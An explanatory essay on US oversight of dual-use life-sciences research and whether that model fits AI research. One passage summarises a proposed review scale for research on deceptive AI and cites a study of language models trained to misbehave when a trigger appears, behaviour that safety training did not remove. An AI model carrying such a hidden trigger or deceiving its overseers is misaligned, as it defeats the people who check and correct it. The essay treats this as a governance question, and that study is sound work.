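# Is life-sciences dual-use research oversight a sound model for overseeing AI research?

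## How the United States has overseen dual-use research in the life sciences

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life-sciences research that scientists do for legitimate reasons but that someone could readily use to cause serious, widespread harm. For example, a study of how a flu virus becomes more contagious can help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in the wild, but it can also help someone make one. From 2012 to 2026, the United States government had a special review system for this research. Scientists checked certain projects against a list of dangerous agents and effects, a committee at their institution judged the risk, and the agency funding the research had to approve the precautions. Some writers on AI policy want a similar review system for AI research. Their critics answer that the life-sciences system flagged very few projects, relied on narrow lists and irritated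 the researchers it covered.

### What "dual use" and "of concern" mean

The term "dual use" has an older sense, which still causes confusion. In export control, dual-use goods are goods with both civilian and military applications, such as a machine tool that can shape parts for cars or missiles, and officials decide which foreign buyers may have them. In the life sciences, the two uses are beneficial use and misuse, and neither has to be military. A terrorist or a disgruntled laboratory worker would be a misuser, but an army laboratory developing a vaccine would not. The US Government's *Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2014) warns against mixing the two senses. It notes that the words "dual use" do not settle which export rules apply, and that some of the agents and experiments it covers fall under the regulations on arms exports rather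 than those for commercial goods.

If "dual use" means open to misuse, the term covers far too much research to be a basis for regulation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, conceded in a set of questions and answers, *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), that much life-sciences research could count as dual use. The words "of concern" identify the small part that deserves special attention. The US Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) defines this part as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge or products that "could be directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat, with possibly broad consequences, to public health, farming, the environment or national security.

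The phrase "reasonably anticipated" requires reviewers to forecast whether research will produce a dangerous result. The result must be more than a bare possibility but need not be certain, and neither the 2012 nor the 2014 policy specifies a probability. Because the test refers to current understanding, the forecast depends on what is known when it is made. A committee that fails to foresee a freak result has not broken the rules, but the researcher must return to the committee if one occurs.

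The phrase "directly misapplied" limits the definition to results that a competent person could use to cause harm more or less as they stand. Without that limit, the definition could cover almost any advance in microbiology, since almost any might contribute to a weapon after enough further work. The government left reviewers to judge how competent the person would have to be and how much further work to allow for. The definition covers knowledge as well as things, so a written method can be DURC even if the laboratory destroys every sample of the organism it made.

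None of this amounted to a ban. In its 2014 policy, the US Government stated explicitly that the label was not a judgment against the research, and that scientists could generally conduct and publish research that carried it.

### From the Fink report to the ferret experiments

American concern about research results, as opposed to pathogens, dates largely from 2001. Early that year, Australian scientists trying to engineer a contraceptive for rodents described a modified mousepox virus that killed even immunized mice. *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes the worry that followed that the same technique might make other pox viruses, including smallpox, deadlier. After the anthrax letters that autumn, Congress passed laws on who could hold, ship and work with dangerous microbes, but those laws had little bearing on what scientists might learn from the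 microbes and publish.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, took up the problem in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report came out in late 2003, carries the date 2004 and generally goes by the name of its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink committee named seven "experiments of concern". They were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
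- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted scientists to submit such experiments to the existing biosafety committees for review before starting them. It did not tie the seven categories to any list of pathogens.

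On its recommendation, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts whose mandate dates from 2004. In 2007 the board distinguished dual-use research of concern (DURC) from dual-use research in general. Its definition of DURC referred simply to "a threat"; the government later adopted the wording with changes, including a requirement that the threat be significant and its consequences broad. The board also outlined a procedure in which a project's lead scientist would make the first assessment and the institution would then review the risk. Successive administrations did not officially respond to this framework for more than four years.

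Two papers on H5N1 ended the wait. This bird flu virus had killed people who caught it from poultry, but it did not spread readily from person to person. In 2011 a group under Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and another under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted manuscripts to *Science* and *Nature*. Each group had produced a mutated form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use because they catch and spread flu much as humans do. Until then scientists had known H5N1 to spread only by direct physical contact.

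By the time the research caused alarm, NIH had funded the Dutch work, the scientists had finished it, and the two manuscripts were awaiting publication. It was too late to change the design of the experiments or refuse to fund them, so the remaining choice was how much to publish. The advisory board reviewed the papers in December 2011 and unanimously recommended against publication unless the scientists removed parts of the methods. It also wanted a way for researchers with a legitimate need to see the missing parts.

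That recommendation caused an uproar because it meant restricting the publication of unclassified science. A group of 40 flu researchers began a year-long moratorium on such experiments. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full, once scientists and officials had dealt with how to explain them to the public. The board had very little power. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told members on the advice of counsel that they had no authority to redact manuscripts. The government could not force the researchers to withhold anything. On 29 and 30 March 2012 the board considered revised versions and more information about the research, and recommended publishing both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Its next charter, in April,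 no longer gave it the job of reviewing specific experiments.

The government issued its first DURC policy on 29 March 2012, the first day of that meeting. Most of the policy can be read as an attempt to avoid ending up in the same position again. It called for review to begin with the proposal, while decisions about the research could still be made, and to continue through the progress reports.

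### One project through the 2014 procedure

The 2012 policy required federal agencies that fund or conduct research to review their portfolios, identify projects that involved a listed agent and a listed effect, and decide which of them were dual use research of concern (DURC). The 2014 policy, in force from 24 September 2015, added a second layer of review at the universities and other institutions where the research takes place, on the theory that people there know their laboratories' work best. In slides explaining the policy, NIH reduced the test to whether a project involves a listed agent, whether it aims to produce a listed effect, and whether it meets the definition of DURC.

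To see how this worked, suppose that a poultry-disease laboratory at a state university, with a federal grant, wants to find out which changes would let a highly pathogenic bird flu virus escape the vaccine that farmers give to hens. The answer would let vaccine makers update the vaccine in advance.

The professor in charge starts with the listed agents, fifteen pathogens and toxins that include the microbes behind anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. Highly pathogenic avian influenza virus is one of the fifteen. That is already enough to oblige her to notify the university's institutional review entity (IRE), the committee that decides whether a project is of concern. The condition that makes review compulsory, or trigger, is thus in the first place the identity of the organism. With her notice she sends her own assessment of whether the work produces, aims to produce or can reasonably be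 expected to produce any of seven experimental effects:

1. The agent or toxin does more harm.
2. It defeats immunity or a vaccine, where there is no clinical or agricultural justification for the work.
3. It resists drugs, vaccines or other measures useful in medicine or farming, or becomes harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse.
5. It infects different hosts or different tissues.
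6. A host population becomes more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent on the list exists again.

The professor might argue that the second effect does not apply because protecting hens is an agricultural justification. But the third effect has no such exception, and a vaccine is a protective measure useful in farming, so on a plain reading the project is still in scope. The IRE confirms that she is using a listed agent, reviews her assessment and makes the final decision about whether any of the effects apply. If it had found that none of the seven did, the review would have ended there, and the professor would only have had to watch for changes in the work.

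An IRE had to have at least five members, who together had enough expertise to judge the institution's research and some knowledge of biosafety, biosecurity and federal policy. Members had to recuse themselves from reviewing any project in which they were involved or had a direct financial interest. The institution could set up a new committee, add people to its existing biosafety committee or use an outside one, including a commercial service.

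The definition itself is the hard part to apply. The committee has to assess the risks and decide whether the hen project could reasonably be expected to give results open to direct misuse on a significant scale. A virus that defeats the vaccine could do great damage to poultry farming, and a malicious person who already had the virus could use a list of the relevant mutations. But flu viruses also evolve around vaccines naturally, and a farm with an outdated vaccine is at risk whether or not the professor publishes. Suppose the committee decides that the project is DURC.

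The university then has 30 calendar days from the review to notify the agency that funds the project. It must do so whatever the committee decides, because the project involves both a listed agent and a listed effect. This requirement let agencies see borderline cases, and an agency that disagreed with a committee had to consult the institution before making its own final determination.

Next the committee identifies the expected benefits of the research and weighs them against the risks. It then works with the professor and the agency on a risk mitigation plan, which sets out the agreed changes that allow the project to proceed. The university has 90 days from the committee's decision to submit a draft plan. After the university submits it, the agency has 30 days to give a first response and a total of 60 days to finalize the plan. If both take all the time allowed, the professor waits 150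 days from the decision to the approved plan, and she should not do the experiments in the meantime.

The US Government set out in 2012 what such a plan could contain. The professor might change the design of the study, for instance by working with a weakened strain. She might add locks, guards or stricter containment, or test whether existing countermeasures still work against the altered virus and report the result in the paper. The plan could also specify where, when and in how much detail she would publish. If these measures were not enough, the agency could ask her to redact parts of the paper voluntarily, or it could classify the research, or refuse or end its funding. The White House science office told the National Academies that, as of June 2017, no agency had reported a plan that used voluntary redaction, the measure that had set off the H5N1 dispute.

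Once the agency has approved the plan, the professor has to follow it. The committee reviews the plan at least once a year while it is active, and the university reports any change in the plan or the project's status within 30 days. If the professor thinks the DURC label is wrong, she can appeal within the university. An institution that broke the policy could lose federal funding, including its other life-sciences grants. The policy did not apply to institutions with no federal funding for life-sciences research, though the government encouraged them to adopt similar oversight.

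### How P3CO review differed

The ferret experiments also led to a separate, more centralized review. From February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, gave special scrutiny to funding requests for certain H5N1 experiments. In the summer of 2014 several federal laboratories had serious safety lapses, and the debate over such work began to shift from deliberate misuse to accidents. That October the government paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research (research that gives an organism a new or stronger trait) on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. After advice from the NSABB in 2016, the White House science office issued guidance in January 2017 titled "Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight", or P3CO, and HHS adopted its own P3CO framework later that year.

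The department conducted P3CO review before funding the research, while the 2014 procedure began with the scientist and a local committee. A proposal could qualify for P3CO review if it involved creating, transferring or using an enhanced pathogen with the potential to cause a pandemic. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, writes in *High Risk Research* (2026) that the reviewers assessed "the risks, benefits, and the researchers' capacity to ensure biosafety". Their job differed somewhat from that of reviewers under the 2014 procedure, because they considered the chance that a careful, well-meaning laboratory would let a pathogen escape as well as the risk of misuse.

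The hen project would probably not have gone to P3CO review, because evading a poultry vaccine does not make a virus more dangerous to people. If the professor had proposed making the same virus spread through the air between mammals, the department would have had to review the proposal before funding it. She would also have faced the DURC procedure, because the two systems overlapped.

### Timeline, 2012 to 2026

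| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 March 2012 | First DURC policy: federal agencies review the research they fund or conduct |
| 24 September 2014 | Second DURC policy adds review by institutions, with effect from 24 September 2015 |
| 17 October 2014 | Government pauses funding for some gain-of-function research |
| January 2017 | White House guidance on P3CO review |
| May 2024 | Merged policy on DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens, due to take effect on 6 May 2025 |
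| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research |
| 20 July 2026 | New policy replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight under the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents |

The merged policy of 2024 was meant to clear up the overlap by placing DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens in two categories of a single system. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) noted that more research might count as DURC under it than before. Institutions had a year to prepare, but the White House issued the executive order one day before the policy was due to take effect. ASPR, the government's preparedness office, then announced in its *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* that agencies would revise or replace the 2024 policy. In June 2025 NIH suspended funding for projects it regarded as dangerous gain-of-function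 research.

The replacement took until the following summer. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding any dangerous gain-of-function research and replaces the list of agents with a definition based on risk. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. In the meantime, projects that NIH had already flagged were to stay paused, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. The 2014 procedure is therefore no longer in force, but it is the version with a record of use and the one people usually mean when they discuss DURC as a model.

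### The different form of AI research

Oversight of life-sciences research relied on a named physical organism, a grant application that described the work in advance, and a university committee. AI research often lacks these. AI researchers commonly post their findings as preprints, papers that go online before any journal has reviewed them, and often release the code at the same time. The research may also produce a trained model, which consists of weights, the numbers a computer has adjusted during training. If the developer publishes them as open weights, anyone can download and copy them, and the developer cannot recall them. Companies also do much of the leading work with their own money and may publish none of it, so neither a grant officer nor a journal editor sees a description. The July 2026 policy hardly touches such research, even when the subject is biology. Its prohibitions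 don't cover purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in the life sciences, as Nextgov reported in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

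## What applying the model to AI research would mean, and the arguments for and against

People who want "something like DURC" for AI research may have in mind any of five things, and these do not have to come together:

- the definition, which states what makes research worrying, namely that someone could directly misuse its results to do serious and widespread harm;
- the trigger, the quick test that makes review compulsory, which in the 2014 procedure was work with one of fifteen listed agents;
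- the local review committee, where people at the institution apply the definition and agree on precautions;
- the funding condition, which gives a university a reason to comply, since it can lose its federal grants if it does not;
- the expectation that authors weigh misuse before they publish.

The expectation about publishing is the least binding of the five. Even in its July 2026 policy, the US Government requires scientists to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks, and it merely suggests that editors consider a stricter review than usual.

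The life-sciences system has not always had all five parts. The 2014 policy added local committees. The July 2026 policy keeps the committees and the funding condition but drops the list.

The parts depend on one another. Without a trigger, every researcher has to apply the definition to every project, and without the funding condition, committees have to rely on goodwill. But one part can be flawed even if the others are sound. The complaint that the lists were too narrow, for example, applies to the trigger, and the committees may still have done good work on the projects that reached them.

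### Who has proposed what

The earliest AI proposals were about publication. In February 2019 OpenAI said it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared malicious uses. Some researchers supported the decision, and others thought it futile or a way of creating hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, listed five things the field would have to settle: what forms release can take, when to use each, how to choose, who should choose, and who should manage and pay for all this. A laboratory that followed this approach would decide what to release, when and to whom, instead of simply publishing or withholding. The paper drew on practice in biology and computer security. It also suggested assessing risk at the start of a project, as ethics boards do for experiments on people,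 but acknowledged that this is difficult because much AI research develops general capabilities, which people can use for many purposes.

*Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) turned the expectation about publishing into a form. Its 2022 survey of people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, received 48 complete responses. 77% of respondents considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse. The sample is small. People who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the share who take no steps may well be higher across the field.

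Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist of eight questions for authors to answer alongside a paper. The questions include whether anyone could use the results for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation, and whether the institution's ethics board has reviewed and approved the work for dual use. Stanford already had a board that reviewed proposals for harm to society. The checklist's definition of dual use, which differs from the DURC definition, covers any malicious reuse of something that researchers made without harmful intent and sets no minimum scale of harm.

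Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) make the fullest case for the model itself in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They argue that nothing inherent in the definition keeps it from applying to AI. In their view, being human creations does not set AI systems apart from pathogens, because the altered H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either.

They are right about the wording they quote, but it is looser than the government's. It covers research that "could reasonably lead to" a threat, and it treats direct misuse as one way to qualify, whereas the official definition requires it. The official definition also begins with the words "life sciences research". A government could easily delete those words, but it would then have to specify how much further work the misuse of an AI result could require and still count as direct. Biologists had at least some experience in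 judging this for pathogens.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis find an AI counterpart for each of the seven experimental effects. They compare a more harmful agent to a language model that produces more persuasive disinformation or strengthens cyberattacks, and defeating a vaccine to outpacing the tools that check facts or detect machine-written text. A wider range of hosts corresponds to cheaper deployment, which lets more people misuse the technology, and a more susceptible host population corresponds to a public that relies on AI-generated content.

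The seven biological effects distinguish one experiment from another, since a project could use a listed agent and produce none of them. But the AI counterparts mostly describe language models in general, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis accordingly conclude that research on language models and generative AI can count as DURC. A committee could not use these categories to decide which of two language-model projects needed attention. Undheim (2024), in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, goes further, with the hypothesis that most, if not all, AI development needs to come under DURC immediately.

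Grinbaum and Adomaitis would have developers test their models for abuse with standard benchmarks, bring in independent people to look for unintended harms, and publish the results with the model. Developers would also check their training data, put hidden marks in machine-written text, and keep their restrictions in proportion to the risk. Developers, users and others would need to agree on who is responsible for what. None of these measures involves a committee reading a research plan. Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit that the funding condition has little influence over the major developers, which rely mainly on private money. They still think the label is worth having, partly for its "symbolic and political value".

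*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) makes a narrower proposal with much more detailed procedures, covering only research on AI systems that deceive. Its structure comes from biosafety levels, the four-step scale that matches a laboratory's precautions to the microbes it handles. Biosafety levels are related to DURC oversight but are not part of it. Under the proposal, an evaluator scores a project from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions: the ethical principles at stake, the severity of possible harm, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. The project's level is its highest score on any dimension.

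At level 1 the researchers need ordinary ethics approval and documentation. At level 2 they also isolate their code and log who has access to it. At level 3 they register the project with their institution, name a person responsible, develop ways to detect the deception while developing the deception itself, and obtain external review before publishing. At level 4 they also notify a government or regulator, undergo outside security audits and redact critical details.

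Starace and colleagues applied the scale to eight published studies, including one they rated at level 3. In that study, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Under this scheme, a team that had discovered a weakness in safety training would have needed outside approval, or at least outside review, before publishing the finding.

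Other recent papers discuss AI systems that do science themselves. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) suggest that funders and institutions could set conditions for AI agents with access to biological design, chemistry, automated experiments or hacking tools. These conditions would include evaluation before use, limits on dangerous capabilities, and logs for auditors. Reviewers would then assess a tool that many projects might share, rather than each project. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists institutional dual-use review among several safeguards, including checks on users, screening by companies that synthesize materials, and human authorization of high-risk experiments. It also warns that suppressing capabilities broadly could hold back medicine and defensive research.

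The proposals in the table have little in common beyond the comparison with biology. A dash means the proposal has no specific version of that part.

| Proposal | Definition | Trigger | Who reviews | What secures compliance | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whittlestone and Ovadya | – | – | Left open | – | Choice of content, timing and audience |
| Kaffee and colleagues | Their own, with no minimum scale | Submission of a paper | Ethics board | Conference checklist | Answers accompany the paper |
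| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | DURC definition | – | Independent testers | Possibly self-regulation | Test results accompany the model |
| Starace and colleagues | Their own choice, for deception | Score on five dimensions | Institution and outside reviewers | Registration; notice to a regulator at level 4 | External review; redaction at level 4 |
| Jimenez and colleagues | – | An agent's access to risky tools | – | Requirements of funders and institutions | – |

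### What US policy has done about computational research

The US government has never applied DURC oversight to AI research in general. The nearest case it has had to decide on is computational biology, where it has been cautious.

The United States Government (2024) addressed in silico research (research done on a computer) in its merged policy's voluntary guidance for work outside the policy's scope. It encouraged institutions to oversee projects that could produce models "directly enabling the design of" an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin, regardless of who funded the projects. The institution would assess the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and data.

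The accompanying United States Government guidance gave the example of a tool that predicts which genetic changes would help such a pathogen escape antibodies. Its developers could respond to the risk by publishing in full, in part or not at all. The guidance acknowledged that the field's best practices were still being developed. Computational work therefore got versions of the local review and the expectation about publishing, but no trigger or funding condition required anyone to adopt them.

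By the time the policy was due to take effect, its coverage of computational research already looked inadequate. In April 2025, the National Academies held a workshop on the risks of publishing computational biology, on the grounds that existing policies focused on physical laboratory work and did not give effective guidance on assessing computational results.

The July 2026 policy's prohibitions don't cover most purely computational work, even the design of new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent resulting from such work in the laboratory. If one scientist designs a more transmissible virus on a computer and another proposes to build it with a federal grant, the policy forbids only the second scientist's project.

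Research that the policy does not prohibit may still be subject to it. The US Government requires institutions with federal life-sciences funding to check all their life-sciences research against the policy's definitions, and it counts bioinformatics as life sciences. The agencies' guidance determines how much checking a computational biologist has to do. The new interagency group on biology and AI is responsible for monitoring developments, but the policy gives it no power to review or stop a project.

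Some researchers want oversight extended to computational pathogen design. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of how well language models use protein-design software, found that leading models matched or exceeded human experts on reasoning and interpretation tasks. It calls for this oversight because researchers can explore on a computer the same modifications that would trigger review of a laboratory experiment. The paper assumes the 2024 policy is in force, but its criticism applies about as well to the July 2026 policy. Neither policy covers AI research that doesn't involve biology, such as work on persuasion or on finding software flaws.

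### The argument against the model

The critics' case has four premises:

1. In the life sciences, DURC oversight did little to identify or contain dangerous research.
2. The design of the system was the reason.
3. The faults in the design would persist if the system were moved to AI research.
4. No redesign could remove the faults without giving up what recommended the model in the first place, namely its working institutions and its standing.

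If all four are true, DURC oversight is not a sound model for AI research.

The usual evidence for premise 1 is that the system flagged very few projects. But it would also have flagged few if there were little dangerous research to find, or if scientists had avoided such research because of the rules. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to estimate how many dangerous projects went unflagged. Experts could review a sample of unflagged projects, without knowing how the original reviewers had judged them, and count those that met the definition.

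On premise 2, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes several problems with past oversight. It says the government sometimes asked non-experts to apply vague standards, such as whether a result was "reasonably anticipated", and often left oversight to the research's main funder and to scientists' self-regulatory bodies. It adds that many of the government's rules bound only those who took its grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also blame the language of official recommendations. They complain that scientists were asked to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard that suits a regulator better than a working biologist.

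In 2024, the United States Government tried to clarify the standard by explaining that a result is reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and not if they would think it possible but highly unlikely. A study could test whether reviewers agree more often when given that explanation.

The misses would be the best evidence about design because they would show which part had failed. If they involved pathogens that were not on the list, the trigger was at fault. If committees had reviewed them and let them through, the fault lay with the definition or the committees. If they came from companies without federal grants, the fault lay with the funding condition. A critic would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as committees with too little time or training.

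Premise 3 needs evidence about whether anything in AI research could serve the same purpose as a list of pathogens, whether reviewers would agree about which projects are dangerous, and how much of the research depends on public money. Some of the life-sciences model's faults might be less serious in AI research. A committee considering an experiment on a virus has to forecast the result, while an AI developer can test a finished model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Such testing comes late in the project, however, and helps only with dangers the tests can detect.

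The dispute over premise 4 is partly about what the model is. If tests of ability replaced the list, outside auditors replaced the university committee, and a law replaced the grant conditions, a critic could fairly say that only the model's name was left. A defender could reply that the model was always meant to have knowledgeable people look for misuse and agree on precautions before results are released, and that the new system would still do this.

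*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* poses a problem for the critic because it diagnoses faults in the design and then proposes a redesign in which a neutral arbiter would enforce the rules. It evidently does not treat those faults as a reason to start over. Evidence that researchers or institutions stop cooperating when the faulty parts change would support premise 4. The July 2026 policy will provide some evidence, since it removed the list and kept the committees.

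### The argument for the model

The supporters' case is shorter:

1. AI research yields findings of the same kind as DURC, which someone could directly misuse to do serious and widespread harm.
2. Some review before release is better than none.
3. Adapting institutions that people already accept is faster than inventing new ones.

Supporters conclude that AI research should have a form of review adapted from the oversight of dual-use research of concern (DURC) in the life sciences. This is logically compatible with the critics' view, since DURC oversight could be a poor model and still be better than nothing. The two sides disagree mainly about what AI research could have instead.

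To test Premise 1, one would ask whether a competent person could do great harm with particular papers or models more or less as they stand. A model with open weights may meet that criterion more easily than a paper describing a method, which the misuser would still have to carry out. Many of the harms that Grinbaum and Adomaitis list, such as a gradual loss of trust in information, could be widespread without being traceable to any one finding.

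The value of reviewing AI research also depends on who gains more from publication, because a finding might meet the DURC definition and still do more good than harm if published. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. They argue that the same cannot be assumed of AI. The balance depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would make the same discovery on their own.

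Premise 2 can be disputed, modest as it sounds, because review has drawbacks and its benefit is uncertain. Grinbaum and Adomaitis fear that less established teams would struggle to comply with strict rules, and Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that restricted release can concentrate power in a few wealthy groups and countries. Holding back a result also achieves little if another laboratory is about to publish it, unless the delay gives others time to prepare a defence. Weighing the benefit against the drawbacks would require knowing how many projects review had changed, how long it had delayed harmless ones, and how soon someone else had released work equivalent to what was held back.

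Comparing a DURC-style committee with no review at all may also be a mistake. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement by Google that it did not make research available without first reviewing the potential for abuse. Where a company already does this, what a DURC-style committee would add depends on how independent and thorough the company's own review is.

Premise 3 claims that people accept the institutions and that adapting them saves time. Surveys of researchers could test the first claim, though biologists' acceptance of a committee would not show that AI researchers would accept one. On the second, the life-sciences system is not an encouraging precedent, because the advisory board's 2007 framework received no official response for more than four years. A fair test of whether adapting institutions saves time would need similar dates for review bodies that started from scratch.

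Authors who think AI research needs more oversight disagree about where to start. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, favour reviewing and revising existing governance structures. Krauel and Frewer (2024), in *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences*, think it is time to consider a new intergovernmental agency to monitor research in all fields. Shevlane and Dafoe want the AI community to look at a broad set of neighbouring fields and then make its own policy. This might take longer than copying an existing policy, but it would not commit AI research to solutions designed for biology.

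## What the small number of flagged projects shows

Critics of DURC oversight usually cite how few projects it flagged. The best-known figures come from a Senate hearing on 26 April 2012, four weeks after the first DURC policy, where Anthony Fauci, then director of NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), described a recent inventory. NIH had found no DURC among 404 projects in its own laboratories and ten cases among 381 projects it funded elsewhere. Seven of the ten involved influenza, according to *Senate committee seeks answers in H5N1 study debate* (2012), a news report from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota research centre. The Spectator's *Anthony Fauci discussed dual-use research in 2012 Senate hearing* quotes Fauci as saying that the other three involved anthrax, plague and botulism. NIH had also checked 147 manuscripts and found none of concern.

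Journals found even less. Rappert collected figures from publishers that check submissions for possible misuse, and they appear below with those from the hearing.

| Who counted | What they checked | Flagged | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH, 2012 | 404 projects in its own laboratories | 0 | 0% | CIDRAP |
| NIH, 2012 | 381 projects it funded elsewhere | 10 | 2.6% | CIDRAP |
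| Department of Homeland Security, 2012 | 225 research projects | 5 to 10 in the highest tier of concern | 2% to 4% | CIDRAP |
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 sent for extra biosecurity review | 0.02% | Rappert |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 | 0.04% | Rappert |

These shares are not comparable. NIH counted only projects with high-consequence pathogens or toxins, which excludes most of biology, while the journals counted every manuscript biologists sent them. NIH's 2.6% and Nature's 0.04% could therefore reflect the same amount of dangerous research. Flagging rarely led to refusal. Nature's editors rejected none of their 28 flagged manuscripts over possible misuse. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific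 merit.

NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents. These later figures are harder to use because adding them up would repeatedly count the many projects that run for several years.

The public does not know how many of those projects NIH designated as DURC. As GAO explains, the 2012 policy required agencies to report regularly to the president's homeland security adviser how many projects used a listed agent, how many of those could reasonably be expected to produce one of the seven effects, and how many met the definition. So the government has these numbers but does not release them. If the 2012 rate for outside projects still held, five to eight out of 200 to 300 projects would be designated. That is a guess from a single inventory, which NIH made when the policy was new.

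According to a slide presentation by NIAID, less than 0.3% of the institute's $4.4 billion budget for the 2015 financial year supported projects that involved DURC. That is at most about $13 million, which might be a few large contracts or a few dozen ordinary grants.

GAO reports that by July 2025 NIH had referred four projects for P3CO review, the department-level check on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Researchers modified three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable for funding, and the department did not fund the fourth. Four projects in about seven years is very few, but review changed or stopped all four, so the low number is weak evidence that the reviewers were idle.

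### Why the number might be low

The explanation most favourable to the system is that dangerous research is rare. Fauci reportedly said that in recent decades NIH had never concluded that it had been wrong to fund or publish a piece of research. This is weak evidence, since NIH was judging its own decisions. Rappert, who relays the remark, finds the low numbers surprising. After 2001 the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence, much of it on civilian research of the kind most likely to raise concern.

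The number may also be low because the rules leave out dangerous research. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that the definition of DURC and the policy's focus missed concerns in several emerging fields, and that the rules did not bind institutions without federal funds. They also thought the rules might restrict some research on listed agents more than necessary. The total could therefore be low even if the rules flagged harmless projects and missed dangerous ones.

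Reviewers may also miss dangerous projects that the rules do cover. The 2014 procedure relied on scientists to assess their own work first, but traditional life-sciences training does not teach them how research could be misused. *Dual Use Research of Concern*, an NIH slide presentation (Patterson, 2012), lists this gap in training among the difficulties of making policy. It also says that deciding whether a project meets the definition is more of a judgment call than making decisions about research on animals or human subjects.

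Rappert gives a reason for misses that has little to do with training. Reviewers consider one project at a time, but science mostly advances in small steps, so a researcher can often argue that earlier work had already suggested a worrying result. The reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, published in 2005, followed a long series of funded and published studies. Someone who reviewed each study separately might reasonably have flagged none of them. Rappert adds that reviewers tend to assume research will bring benefits but expect evidence for the risks.

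For P3CO review, the count also depended on which projects NIH chose to refer. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined NIH's awards to EcoHealth Alliance, a research nonprofit. NIH had used its discretion not to refer that research for outside review because it had decided the work did not involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen and could not reasonably be expected to create one. The count leaves out any project NIH does not refer, whether or not that decision is right.

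Finally, researchers may change or drop dangerous work before anyone counts it. Rappert cites a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science with an interest in the life sciences. Nearly one in six respondents said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism, for instance by not doing a study or communicating it differently. Only 16% of those surveyed responded, and people worried about misuse were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be much lower. But even a small fraction of the reported share would outnumber the formal flags.

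In a 2013 case, scientists who had found what they reported as a new type of botulinum toxin consulted several federal agencies on their own initiative. They then published without the genetic sequence, which they planned to withhold until an antitoxin existed.

Under NIH's procedure, if a NIAID committee thinks a proposal needs P3CO review, the applicants can go through the review, change or remove the experiments in question, or submit a new proposal, according to GAO. An applicant who removes a dangerous experiment achieves the policy's aim without adding to the total of four projects.

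### Looking for unflagged research

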